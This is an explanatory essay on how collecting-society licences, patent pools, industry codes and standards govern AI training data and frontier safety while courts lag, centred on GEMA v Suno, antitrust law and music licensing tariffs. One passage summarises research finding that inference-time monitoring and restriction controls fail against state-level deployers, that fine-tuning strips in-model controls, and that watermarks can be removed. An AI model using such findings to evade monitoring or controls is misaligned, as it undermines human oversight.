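# Private collective agreements as AI governance while courts and legislatures lag

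## The gap in the law and the agreements that fill it

In a private collective agreement, companies, rights holders or both set common terms for many parties without waiting for a legislature or court to do so. Composers began pooling their rights this way in the nineteenth century, and patent owners, banks and chemical manufacturers have since made similar agreements. In artificial intelligence, such agreements now address two questions that the law has not fully settled: what developers owe for the songs, books and articles they use to train models, and what precautions they must take with their most capable models.

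Since September 2024, GEMA, Germany's collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, has offered a licence for services that generate music with AI. A collecting society licenses the works of many rights holders together, collects the fees and shares them out. GEMA's *Two components* gives the price as 30 per cent of the provider's net income from its generator, with a minimum royalty tied to the amount of output. Suno, an American company, sells subscriptions to a service that generates finished songs from a typed request. It has more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Suno did not take the licence. It admitted training on GEMA's songs without paying and denied that it owed anything, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

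GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 and largely won at first instance on 31 July 2026. A case summary by the law firm CMS described the judgment as not yet final, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported that Suno was considering an appeal. Suno still sells its generator, and no court of last resort has decided whether it must pay GEMA's price or anything at all.

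### Why the law is late

A final judgment takes years. Universal Music and Sony Music sued Suno in Boston in June 2024, and twenty-seven months later the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, has also been slow. A Hungarian operator of web portals sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles in 2023 and 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, a Budapest court referred questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the judges heard argument in March 2026. The Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges deliberate, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges have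 yet to rule, and the Hungarian court must then apply their judgment to the dispute.

Developers replace models faster than courts rule on them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the Munich case concerned songs in the training data of Suno's v3 model. Forty days after the judgment, Suno released v6, which the company says it trained from scratch on different data, and it planned to retire its earlier models the same day. The ruling still matters for damages and for future defendants, but it gives much less guidance on models trained on licensed recordings.

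Courts also depend on what the parties can prove. Two of the four questions in *Like Company* concern whether training a language model requires the publisher's permission. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court to declare both inadmissible. He considered them hypothetical, partly because no evidence showed that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Few publishers could produce such evidence, because developers and data intermediaries know what went into a training set and authors generally have no way of finding out (Kochetkov, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, 2026).

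Legislatures face a different problem, which scholars of technology policy call the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to steer, but lawmakers cannot foresee its effects, and by the time those effects are clear, it is hard to change. Kochetkov sees the copyright dispute as an example. Several attempts to legislate have failed. Representative Adam Schiff introduced a bill in April 2024 that would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for large models, in September 2024. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability.

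### Where the law stands in December 2026

No US statute settles whether a developer may train on copyrighted works without permission. The answer depends on fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed uses and that judges apply case by case. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market. Trial judges have disagreed about AI training, and Kochetkov, whose survey covers the law up to June 2026, calls the doctrine unsettled. Suno's lawyers call its copying "quintessential fair use", according to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026). As of September, the Boston court had not ruled on that defence.

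The European Union does have a statute, but its reach is disputed. Its text-and-data-mining exception permits automated analysis of works to which the developer has lawful access, unless the rights holder has reserved them. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) thinks the exception generally covers training a language model, but the opinion does not bind the judges and sometimes offers "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions. The Munich court held that the exception does not cover songs that Suno's model had memorised. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a law could permit training and still forbid a model that stores songs and plays them back. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright and to publish a summary of the training content, but neither duty gives authors a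 claim to payment.

No federal statute in the United States requires frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability) to show that a model is safe before releasing it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

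The AI Act requires more from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. This is a form of co-regulation, in which private parties write or apply the detailed rules and the state gives them legal effect. A frontier developer in Europe therefore knows that it must take precautions, but no court has ruled on how many are enough. Developers of music generators face a more basic uncertainty, because they do not know whether they owe anything at all.

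### Private ordering and its instruments

Lawyers speak of private ordering when parties make and enforce rules among themselves, instead of taking them from a legislature or a court. Two neighbours who agree where a fence should run are practising private ordering, but a collective agreement sets common terms for many parties at once. The term "collective agreement" often means a union contract, but in its wider sense it also covers a licence for a million songs or a safety pledge by a dozen companies. Such agreements are vulnerable to holdouts, which are parties that stay out of an agreement that needs them to succeed. Suno has been a holdout from GEMA's tariff. Universal and Sony are holdouts from Suno's own licensing programme, and v6 contains none of their recordings.

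*Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) gives the usual economic explanation for why users agree to pay before a court says they must. When a use involves very many works and owners, negotiating each permission can cost more than the permission is worth. Users then either give up the use or go ahead without paying, even where both sides would have gained from a deal. A common licence removes most of that cost. It also gives users certainty, because the limits of fair use are unclear and a licensee no longer risks an award of damages. *Collective Management* favours such licences, and it appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells them. The paper acknowledges that the scope of fair use can influence what a licence is worth. A developer will pay little for a licence if it expects to win in court and much more if it expects to lose, so the price already reflects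 the unsettled law.

Four instruments recur across industries.

Rights holders authorise a collecting society to act for them, and it sells users a blanket licence, which covers everything in its catalogue at one price. The society divides the fees among the rights holders by its own rules. A user who stops paying loses the licence, and the society can sue for infringement if the user keeps using the works. A society can normally license only the works of those who have joined, but some countries also have extended collective licences. Once a society represents a substantial number of rights holders in a category, a statute extends its licence to the others in that category unless they opt out.

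In a patent pool, several patent owners agree to license their patents as one package. The arrangement suits products such as video players, which may depend on patents from many firms. An administrator usually offers the package to manufacturers on published terms and divides the royalties among the owners by a formula. The owners can sue a manufacturer that sells without a licence for patent infringement, and a licensee that underpays faces a claim under the contract.

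An industry code is a set of promises about conduct that companies adopt together, often at a government's urging. Each company promises, for example, to test a model before release or to publish a safety policy, partly in return for the same promise from its competitors and partly in the hope of official goodwill. Money seldom changes hands. Breach usually carries no contractual penalty, although a trade association may expel a member that ignores its code.

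A standard contract is a template that parties across a market use for their own separate deals. A trade association or an influential firm drafts it and need not be a party to any of those deals. Banks, for example, trade derivatives under a master agreement from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. Each contract binds only its two signatories, but thousands of pairs sign the same terms, so the terms work as common rules, and a court's reading of a clause in one dispute guides everyone else who uses it. If one party breaches the contract, the other can sue or, where the terms allow, end the deal.

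### What makes an agreement bind

These agreements differ mostly in what happens to a party that breaks them. Enforceable contracts carry the strongest sanctions, because a court or an arbitrator can award damages or order the offender to stop. One example is Warner Music's settlement of its copyright suit against Suno. Axios reported that Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on fully licensed material. If Suno had broken that promise, Warner could have sued for breach of the settlement, a claim any commercial court can decide, without first having to win the unsettled argument about fair use.

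Other agreements hold because a party that breaks them loses a benefit reserved for members. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described the classic case in 1992. New York's diamond dealers settle disputes inside their own club, and a dealer who defies its arbitrators can lose access to the trading floor. In AI, the benefit might be a catalogue of recordings or early warning of attacks on models. The group can impose this sanction without a court, but it works only if the benefit is worth more than the gains from cheating and the group can withhold it from outsiders.

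Reputation is the easiest of the three to set up. A company that signs a public code risks losing the support of customers, employees, investors and officials if it breaks its word. Business partners can apply the same pressure. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that leaving Universal's and Sony's data out of v6 was part of getting partners "more comfortable". But reputation works only when someone can detect the breach. An author who cannot find out whether a developer trained on a book cannot accuse the developer of breaking a promise to leave it out. Contracts have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a contract can include a right to audit and a court can order a party to hand over records.

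### Why antitrust law enters

Many of these agreements join companies that would otherwise compete, which can draw scrutiny under competition law. A collecting society quotes one price for songwriters who might otherwise have undercut one another, and a patent pool does the same for inventors. Developers that jointly promise to hold back a product are restricting supply, whatever their motive. In the music litigation, Suno has already accused the labels suing it of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly", according to Music Business Worldwide.

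Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would outlaw nearly every contract, so courts have developed two main tests for applying it. Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without considering their reasons or effects. Price-fixing between rivals is the standard example. If two music-generator companies agreed to charge the same subscription fee, a plaintiff would need to prove the agreement and the harm it suffered, and the companies could not defend themselves by showing that the fee was reasonable or that they needed it to survive.

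Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They usually do this in steps. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants may then show a benefit to competition, such as a product that none of them could offer alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit. Other benefits, such as public safety, count only if the defendants can connect them to competition.

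An agreement does not always fall clearly under one test. A blanket licence fixes a price among competing songwriters, but in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) the US Supreme Court declined to treat it as per se illegal, largely because immediate access to a whole catalogue is a product that no songwriter could sell alone. The choice of test matters because defendants often win under the rule of reason but have almost no defence on the merits under the per se rule. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union draws a similar line between agreements whose object is to restrict competition and those that an authority must examine for their effects, but it lets the parties to either kind argue that the benefits to consumers justify the restriction.

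## Four views of what private agreements can do

Scholars, officials and developers disagree about what private agreements can achieve. Some think companies and rights holders write better rules than a legislature can while a technology is new. Others think such rules mostly protect the companies that write them. A third group thinks the rules bind only companies that would have behaved well anyway. A fourth thinks agreements work when the state backs them. These views overlap, and a person can hold one about music licences and another about safety pledges.

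### Private agreements govern better than early law

The economic case for collective agreements is that they reduce the number of deals needed. If 50 developers want to use works owned by 1,000 rights holders, and every developer negotiates with every owner, they need 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 separate deals. If the owners authorise one intermediary to act for all of them, each owner and each developer signs once, for a total of 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 deals. At an assumed $500 a deal, the total cost falls from $25 million to $525,000. A fifty-first developer would need 1,000 more deals without the intermediary and only one with it. These figures exclude the cost of running the intermediary and of getting 1,000 owners to agree on how to divide the money, which can be considerable. Schovsbo, in *The Necessity to collectivize copyright*, gives this saving in transaction costs and the protection of authors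 as the two usual reasons for managing copyright collectively.

A legislature could achieve the same saving by fixing a price and letting anyone who pays it use the works, but the American legal scholar Robert Merges preferred to leave the task to the owners. His *Contracting into liability rules* (1996) relies on a distinction between two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, nobody may use a work without the owner's consent, and a court will order an infringer to stop. Under a liability rule, anyone may use the work but must pay a price that a court or legislature sets. Merges thought many scholars had overlooked how owners respond when bargaining is expensive. They had assumed that liability rules work better in that case, because users would otherwise never get permission.

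An owner with a right to refuse can make users negotiate. In an established industry, the same owners and users deal with each other year after year, so it is worth paying once for an institution that makes every later deal cheaper. The owners therefore form a collecting society or a patent pool. By joining, each owner gives up the right to refuse and accepts payment by a formula, so the members create their own liability rule. People who know the trade set the price, and they can vary it by type of use and change it when the market changes. A legislature tends to choose one figure and keep it. In 1909 the US Congress set the royalty for a mechanical copy of a song, such as a piano roll, at two cents, and the rate stayed there until 1978. Merges concluded that lawmakers should give owners strong rights and let them build the licensing system themselves. He returned to the growth of such institutions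 in *Institutions for intellectual property transactions* (1999), with patent pools as the main example.

Mark Lemley, another American legal scholar, argued in *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012) that parties can bargain around a price that a legislature got wrong. Merges had reasoned that owners can trade away a right to refuse, but that the parties seemed to be stuck with a bad price. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes more recent deals in which owners of intellectual property bargained around a set price and gained more control over their content. If Lemley is right, private institutions can grow whether the law gives owners a right to refuse or a set price, so the case for them does not depend on strong property rights, though it still depends on users owing something. If US courts hold that training is fair use, authors will have neither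 a right to refuse nor a statutory price to bargain around.

Owners also need a way to make people keep their bargains. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) showed that the diamond trade did much of this without the courts. New York's Diamond Dealers Club had 2,000 members and could fine or expel one who took a dispute with another member to court instead of to its arbitrators. Dealers had other reasons to avoid the courts, since judgments came slowly, damages were hard to predict, and many dealers could not easily raise money while they waited. The club kept a judgment secret as long as the loser paid promptly, which protected the loser's reputation. Moving abroad offered little escape, because the club belonged to a federation of twenty exchanges that had to enforce one another's judgments as far as local law allowed.

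The dealers also wrote rules that an outsider would probably not have thought of. A buyer could make an offer by sealing a stone in an envelope and signing across the seal, and the offer normally stood until one o'clock the next day. A buyer who regretted the offer might try to avoid the seller's acceptance by refusing all visitors and calls until the time ran out. The club therefore let the seller write an acceptance on the envelope and have a board member certify the time. Bernstein concluded, however, that private rules prevail over legal ones only where people in the trade find that following the private rules serves their interests.

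The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for the conditions under which such arrangements last. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common alpine meadow than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

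Ostrom found eight features in the systems that had lasted for generations. Members knew who belonged and what they shared. The rules suited local conditions, and the people bound by them could help change them. Monitors answered to the members, penalties began small and rose with repeated offences, and members could settle disputes cheaply. Governments left the members free to organise, and larger systems were built from smaller groups nested inside bigger ones. Frontier developers could meet some of these conditions fairly easily, since they are few and know one another. But monitoring would be much harder for them than for herders who share a pasture, because they cannot easily see inside one another's data centres.

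*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) extends the case to AI, focusing on voluntary standards, which are detailed specifications that companies, engineers and often civil-society groups agree on in a standards body. A standard might cover how to test a model for bias or how to report a flaw to its developer. Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" approach. An ideal system of rules would be expert, quick, cheap to enforce and democratically accountable, but these qualities conflict, because public accountability takes time and the best-informed people often work for the companies. They argue that the fair comparison is with regulators as they exist, and they borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana" fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one.

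Those regulators have two main tools, and Mueller and Yoo think both suit AI badly. A regulator can prescribe a technical method, but companies must then keep using it after it goes out of date. Or it can prescribe a result, such as a limit on factory emissions, but the harms from AI can seldom be measured as a single quantity. Voluntary standards, by contrast, have to compete for users. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi overtook it because it had better range and speed. Standards bodies also compete with each other. Tim Berners-Lee and other early browser developers formed the World Wide Web Consortium because they were tired of delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Standards can also be adopted across borders without a treaty, and they give concrete guidance to small companies that cannot afford specialists.

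Mueller and Yoo largely concede that the Wi-Fi example has a weakness as a guide to safety. A company gains from adopting Wi-Fi because its products then work with everyone else's, but it may gain nothing, at least at first, from adopting a standard against algorithmic bias. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes AI systems that increasingly come from a chain of several companies, so compatibility may be a growing concern. That would encourage companies to adopt standards for connecting their components more than standards for restraint.

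### Agreements protect the companies that write them

A company that helps write a rule knows what the rule will cost it and can press for the version that costs its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. If an industry code requires $20 million of testing for each new model, a developer with 100 million users pays 20 cents per user, while a newcomer with 1 million users pays $20 per user. The large developer can gain an advantage over its rivals even if it supports the code in good faith and pays its full share.

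An agreement can also withhold something that newcomers need, such as a catalogue of recordings, a set of patents or warnings about attacks. This makes the diamond club look less benign. By Bernstein's figures, about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a member. Candidates needed two years in the industry, and the club displayed each candidate's picture for ten days so that members could object. The board could end a new member's two-year probation for any reason, and the sons and daughters of members faced easier rules. Bernstein thought that lack of space limited membership more than these rules did. Even so, the club's judgments were effective because expulsion hurt members, and the same control over membership could also be used to keep out competitors.

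Reducing the number of deals has a similar drawback. An intermediary that replaces 50,000 deals with 1,050 also leaves each developer with a single seller, so a developer that finds the price too high cannot buy the same package elsewhere. Large developers may be able to pay and pass the cost on, while small ones give up.

Officials have applied this reasoning to frontier AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, responded the following week (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. He objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust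 exemption at the same time. The regulations, he said, would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". An exemption would then let the incumbents stop competing with one another, so they would face little pressure from new entrants or existing rivals.

The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is a lasting protection against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", but they accept some cooperation and offer a structure for safety talks that companies could use until Washington takes the lead.

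None of this shows that the companies invented the danger. A rule can both reduce a real risk and shut out newcomers. Ferguson's remarks were about motives and incentives, not the terms of any particular agreement, and those terms matter a great deal. A code might exempt small developers, admit outsiders at the same price as founders, or give the final say to someone who does not work for a member.

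Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can capture a standards body but think the problem is manageable, partly because the government can police anticompetitive conduct among those who write the standards. This argument is weaker for a joint slowdown, because the companies want an exemption from the law the government would use to police them.

### Agreements bind only the willing

A voluntary agreement attracts companies that can easily meet its terms. A developer that already tests its models loses little by promising to do so, but one that plans to skip testing has a strong reason not to sign. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that any company has changed its behavior.

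Signatories can also cheat. Suppose breaking a promise is worth G to a company, others detect the breach with probability p, and they can then impose a loss of S. A company that cares only about money keeps its word if p × S is at least G. With a 30 per cent chance of detection and a loss of $1 billion, the expected penalty is $300 million, which will not deter such a company if it expects to make $500 million by releasing its model early. For a company that never joined, S may be close to zero, because it has no membership to lose and has broken no promise.

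Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion. They find that governance below the level of the state is common and reduces some risks, but is not enough when a person or company gains more from a harmful act than it loses through the disapproval of others. They expect this to be the usual case with AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, sees the same weakness in the voluntary risk-assessment framework under the US government's Executive Order 14409. Companies can follow the framework quickly and may help to write it, but officially only reputation and public scrutiny hold them to it. Restraint by some companies can also make it more profitable for others to refuse to join, because a developer that releases a product all its competitors are holding back has the market to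 itself.

If one company refuses to join an agreement, the effect depends on the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. Composers may still receive most of the money due to them if nine music services in ten pay for the songs they use. But if nine developers in ten stop their models from helping to make a biological weapon, a person who wants one can use the tenth developer's model. Watermarks, hidden signals that developers add to generated text or images so that others can recognise them as AI-generated, have the same limitation. A detector can find only a signal that a developer has added, so a forger can use a model that adds no watermark, or run an openly available model and delete the code that adds one.

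*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives evidence that better technology does not remove the difficulty. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at inference, when a trained model answers requests. The underlying technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but this readiness holds only if the deployer (the company that runs the model for its users) cooperates and the users have low or medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further) can remove the controls inside it, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. One researcher assigned the ratings, and a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings cover major commercial providers, so they are probably too high for models that people run on their own machines.

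People who hold this view conclude that only law can deal with the dangerous case, because a legislature can bind a company that never agreed to anything. It can also order inspections and impose penalties much larger than the loss of a membership. But this conclusion assumes that the state can find the company and has power over it. A court may have no more power than a trade association over a foreign government or an anonymous user with a downloaded model.

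Legislators can also regulate the wrong thing. Ansari points out that a model that does more computation on each request might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that would otherwise need 10^26, which would put it below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. These are objections to relying on law alone, and they do not make a voluntary pledge any better at restraining a domestic company that refuses to sign it.

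### Agreements work when the state stands behind them

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two deficits in how rules for AI are made. Legislatures and regulators have a technical deficit because they struggle to turn legal duties into technical requirements quickly enough. Companies have the technical knowledge, but if they write the standards by themselves, they also decide how much risk the public should bear, which Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate frontier developers.

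One proposal is a market for regulation, in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and each company must buy supervision from one of them. The private regulators work out the detailed methods and compete to find cheaper or better ones, while the government checks their results and can withdraw a licence. The policy writer Dean Ball's proposal for state-authorised private certifiers divides the work similarly. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, draw a general lesson from railroads, financial markets and the internet: private governance can do some things that governments cannot, but there are tasks that only governments can perform. The clearest of these is forcing an unwilling company to comply.

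A government can support an agreement by being ready to legislate, without creating a new institution. Suppose a statute would cost a company $100 million, and a convincing industry code would cut the chance of the statute from 60 per cent to 30 per cent. The company should be willing to spend up to $30 million on the code. If nobody expects a statute, the code has no value as protection against one, and the company will spend only what its customers demand or its managers think is right.

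Mueller and Yoo themselves rely on this mechanism. They call the threat of public intervention one of the most powerful forces against weak standards, and they want the government to keep the threat credible by watching the industry and periodically reviewing the need to act. Their argument for private governance thus depends in part on a state that could govern instead. The same reasoning suggests that a company will adopt a code only strong enough to avoid a statute, which may be weaker than the public needs.

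Existing law also provides some support. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that falsely claims to follow a standard, so a company that advertises a voluntary promise can face legal action for breaking it. Even before a legislature votes on a standard, courts can use it to judge negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. As Mueller and Yoo explain, a company that followed a widely accepted standard could offer this as evidence of reasonable care, though a court might still find against it.

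Legislators can also adopt a private text as a first draft. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how US state legislatures point companies towards voluntary frameworks such as the AI Risk Management Framework, from the federal standards agency NIST, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The legislature gets detailed rules without writing them, and companies that already follow the framework have less to change. The public gets rules that engineers have had a chance to try, though it had little say in drafting them.

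Private agreements tend to appear because the state is late, and a state that is too slow to pass a law may also be too slow to threaten one convincingly or to supervise the regulators it licenses. Supporters can reply that setting a goal and checking results requires less technical knowledge than writing every rule. That is plausible for some goals, but Mueller and Yoo's doubts about measuring harm from AI apply here too, since a government cannot check a result that nobody can measure. People who share Ferguson's suspicion can object more strongly that if the largest developers write a code to suit themselves, newcomers can decline to sign it only until the state gives it legal force.

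### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, beginning with whether agreements fill the gap at all. If Merges's account is right, owners and users who deal with each other for long enough should arrive at AI licences at prices acceptable to both. Signed deals alone do not confirm this. If developers pay mainly after losing a case, or to end a lawsuit they expect to lose, the courts are responsible for much of the result. And if an author accepts a small payment because they cannot afford to sue, their acceptance does not show that the price is right.

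Ferguson's suspicion implies that newcomers will fare worse after an agreement than before it. They might pay more than the founders, get access later, or leave the market. A licence that anyone can buy on published terms would count against the suspicion, especially if new companies then enter. An agreement that raises everyone's costs equally is harder to judge, because it can still drive out the smallest firms, some of which might have failed anyway.

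It is easiest to tell whether companies keep their promises when doing so has become expensive, because all four views are consistent with a company doing what it would have done anyway. If signatories delay profitable products to honour a code that no court will enforce, reputation is a stronger force than the chance of detection and the size of the penalties would suggest. If they abandon the code when a rival moves ahead, the sceptics are right about codes, although they might still be wrong about contracts.

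Other companies, not only legislatures, can put pressure on companies that refuse to join an agreement. A cloud provider can refuse to rent computers to a developer that has signed nothing, and a large customer can refuse to buy from it. If such refusals work often enough, an agreement among a few well-placed companies can reach many others. But this kind of joint exclusion worries antitrust officials, and an agreement has no force if a court strikes it down. The case for private governance therefore depends on antitrust law allowing the most important agreements, including those that restrict what competitors may sell.

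The views also differ on what happens once legislators act. Those who want the state to back private agreements expect legislation to borrow from them, as some American states have borrowed from NIST. Merges would expect a statutory price to serve the industry worse than one its members had negotiated themselves. A code could also delay legislation by persuading legislators that the companies have the problem under control. Whether that delay does harm depends on how well the companies follow the code in the meantime.

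## Do collecting societies settle what AI companies owe for training data?

Music is a good test of Merges's view that owners and users will build their own licensing system, because songwriters have licensed their work to customers through collecting societies for more than a century. Since 2024, some of those societies have offered licences for AI training.

### How a society turns songs into royalties

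A collecting society gets its mandate from its members. A songwriter signs a contract that lets the society license certain uses of their songs, such as broadcasts and public performances. Societies in different countries also authorise one another, so a café owner in Hamburg can get permission for a Brazilian song from GEMA, Germany's music collecting society. It has more than 100,000 members and represents over two million rights owners worldwide.

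The society then publishes a tariff, which is a price list by type of use. A café might pay a fee based on its floor area, and a radio station might pay a percentage of its advertising revenue. Each gets a blanket licence, which lets it play any song in the catalogue as often as it likes. Because the fee does not depend on which songs are played, the society needs separate information to decide whom to pay. Radio stations send in logs of what they broadcast. Cafés keep no logs, so the society takes samples or uses the logs of similar users. It also looks for businesses that play music without a licence.

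The society deducts its costs and divides the rest. Suppose a radio station pays €100,000 a year, the society keeps 15 per cent, and one writer's songs make up 0.2 per cent of the music on air. Those songs earn €170, which the writer normally shares with a publisher.

A music generator makes monitoring and distribution much harder. A radio station can log the songs it plays, but no log shows which existing songs contributed to a newly generated one. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the model, and every song in the training set may have changed them slightly. The society can still charge a percentage of revenue, but it has no obvious way to divide the money. It also cannot easily tell from outside whether a developer used its catalogue.

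### What ASCAP needed before people paid

ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, began in New York in 1914 with a problem much like GEMA's. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers control over public performances for profit, but restaurants argued that their customers paid for food and got the music free. The composer Victor Herbert, one of ASCAP's founders, sued Shanley's, a Broadway restaurant where singers had performed one of his songs. He lost in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled for him in 1917. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "If music did not pay it would be given up." ASCAP could then threaten restaurants and hotels with lawsuits it would probably win. Even so, it paid its members no royalties until 1921.

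Radio later became ASCAP's most important customer. When ASCAP sought much higher fees for 1941, the networks stopped playing its songs. They switched to out-of-copyright songs and music from Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), a rival society that broadcasters had founded in 1939. After about ten months, ASCAP settled for less than it had asked. A court had confirmed its right to charge, but broadcasters could still find other music.

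The Justice Department had meanwhile sued both societies under the Sherman Act. In 1941 each accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. ASCAP's decree left members free to license their songs directly and barred the society from charging similar users different prices. A 1950 amendment required ASCAP to license anyone who applied and let a federal judge set a reasonable fee if the two sides could not agree. BMI's decree gained a similar fee-setting procedure in 1994.

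These restraints helped the societies when the television network CBS sued them in 1969. CBS wanted to pay only for the songs it used, and it argued that charging one price for a whole catalogue was price-fixing. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979) the Supreme Court took the decrees into account when it declined to treat the blanket licence as automatically illegal, and it sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason. Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, agreed that blanket licences are not always illegal but thought this one failed that test, because two societies controlled nearly all the music a network could want and offered it all or nothing. The appeals court ruled for the societies in 1980 because CBS had not shown that buying rights directly from songwriters was impractical.

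American courts thus accepted a collective price, but users could avoid it by dealing directly with songwriters or ask a judge to reduce it. In Germany, the price is regulated by statute. GEMA must license on reasonable terms, and a user who disputes the fee can go to an arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office and then to court. In the meantime, the user can pay the part it accepts, deposit the rest and keep using the music. Suno could have disputed the price this way while holding a licence, but it took the greater risk of denying that it needed one.

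### The price of a music licence

GEMA bases its tariff on "net income", which seems to mean receipts rather than profit, because the tariff covers subscription fees and other revenue from the generated output. Every provider that serves the German market needs the licence, wherever it trained its model. The tariff has a second component for people who later make money from generated songs, for example by playing them as background music in a shop or putting them on a streaming platform. GEMA wants at least the share it would receive for a song written by a person, so a shop would save nothing on GEMA's royalties by switching to generated music.

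A service with €10 million of net income, all of it in Germany, would owe GEMA €3 million. A service with almost no income would owe the minimum, but GEMA's description gives no rate for it. Assume, purely for illustration, a minimum of 1 cent per song and a service that generates 20 million songs a year. The minimum is then €200,000. If it works as a floor, as minimum royalties usually do, the service pays whichever is larger:

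fee = max(30% × net income, €0.01 × number of songs)

GEMA's licence covers compositions. Recordings are separate property, mostly held by record companies, and a developer that trains on recordings may need permission from both sets of owners. The table shows what the service would pay if the owners of recordings asked for the same terms.

| Net income | 30 per cent share | Assumed minimum | Owed to GEMA | Owed to both groups | Left for all other costs |
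|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €3 million | €200,000 | €3 million | €6 million | €4 million |
| €500,000 | €150,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 | €400,000 | €100,000 |
| €0 | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 | €400,000 | –€400,000 |

A total of 60 per cent would be close to what Spotify says it pays out for songs and recordings together, which is roughly two-thirds of its music revenue. But owners of recordings usually receive several times as much from streaming as songwriters and publishers do. If they wanted even three times GEMA's share, they would ask for 90 per cent, and the service would owe 120 per cent of its income. GEMA's 30 per cent is therefore workable only if record companies accept a much smaller proportion than they get from streaming, or if GEMA settles for less.

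In September 2025, STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence, although GEMA had published its tariff earlier. Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, had already signed up. Simon Gozzi of STIM told Desmarais, in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*, that developers would pay licence fees and a share of revenue, including an upfront amount for training. He would not say whether the deal compensated anyone for songs that AI companies had already scraped.

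STIM divides income from training and income from output differently. STIM says money for training is split equally among all the works in the licence. If a developer paid €100,000 to train on 50,000 works, each would earn €2, however popular it was. Money from output goes to the songs that influenced the output, as estimated by a separate company such as Sureel. These estimates are meant to replace the radio station's log of songs played.

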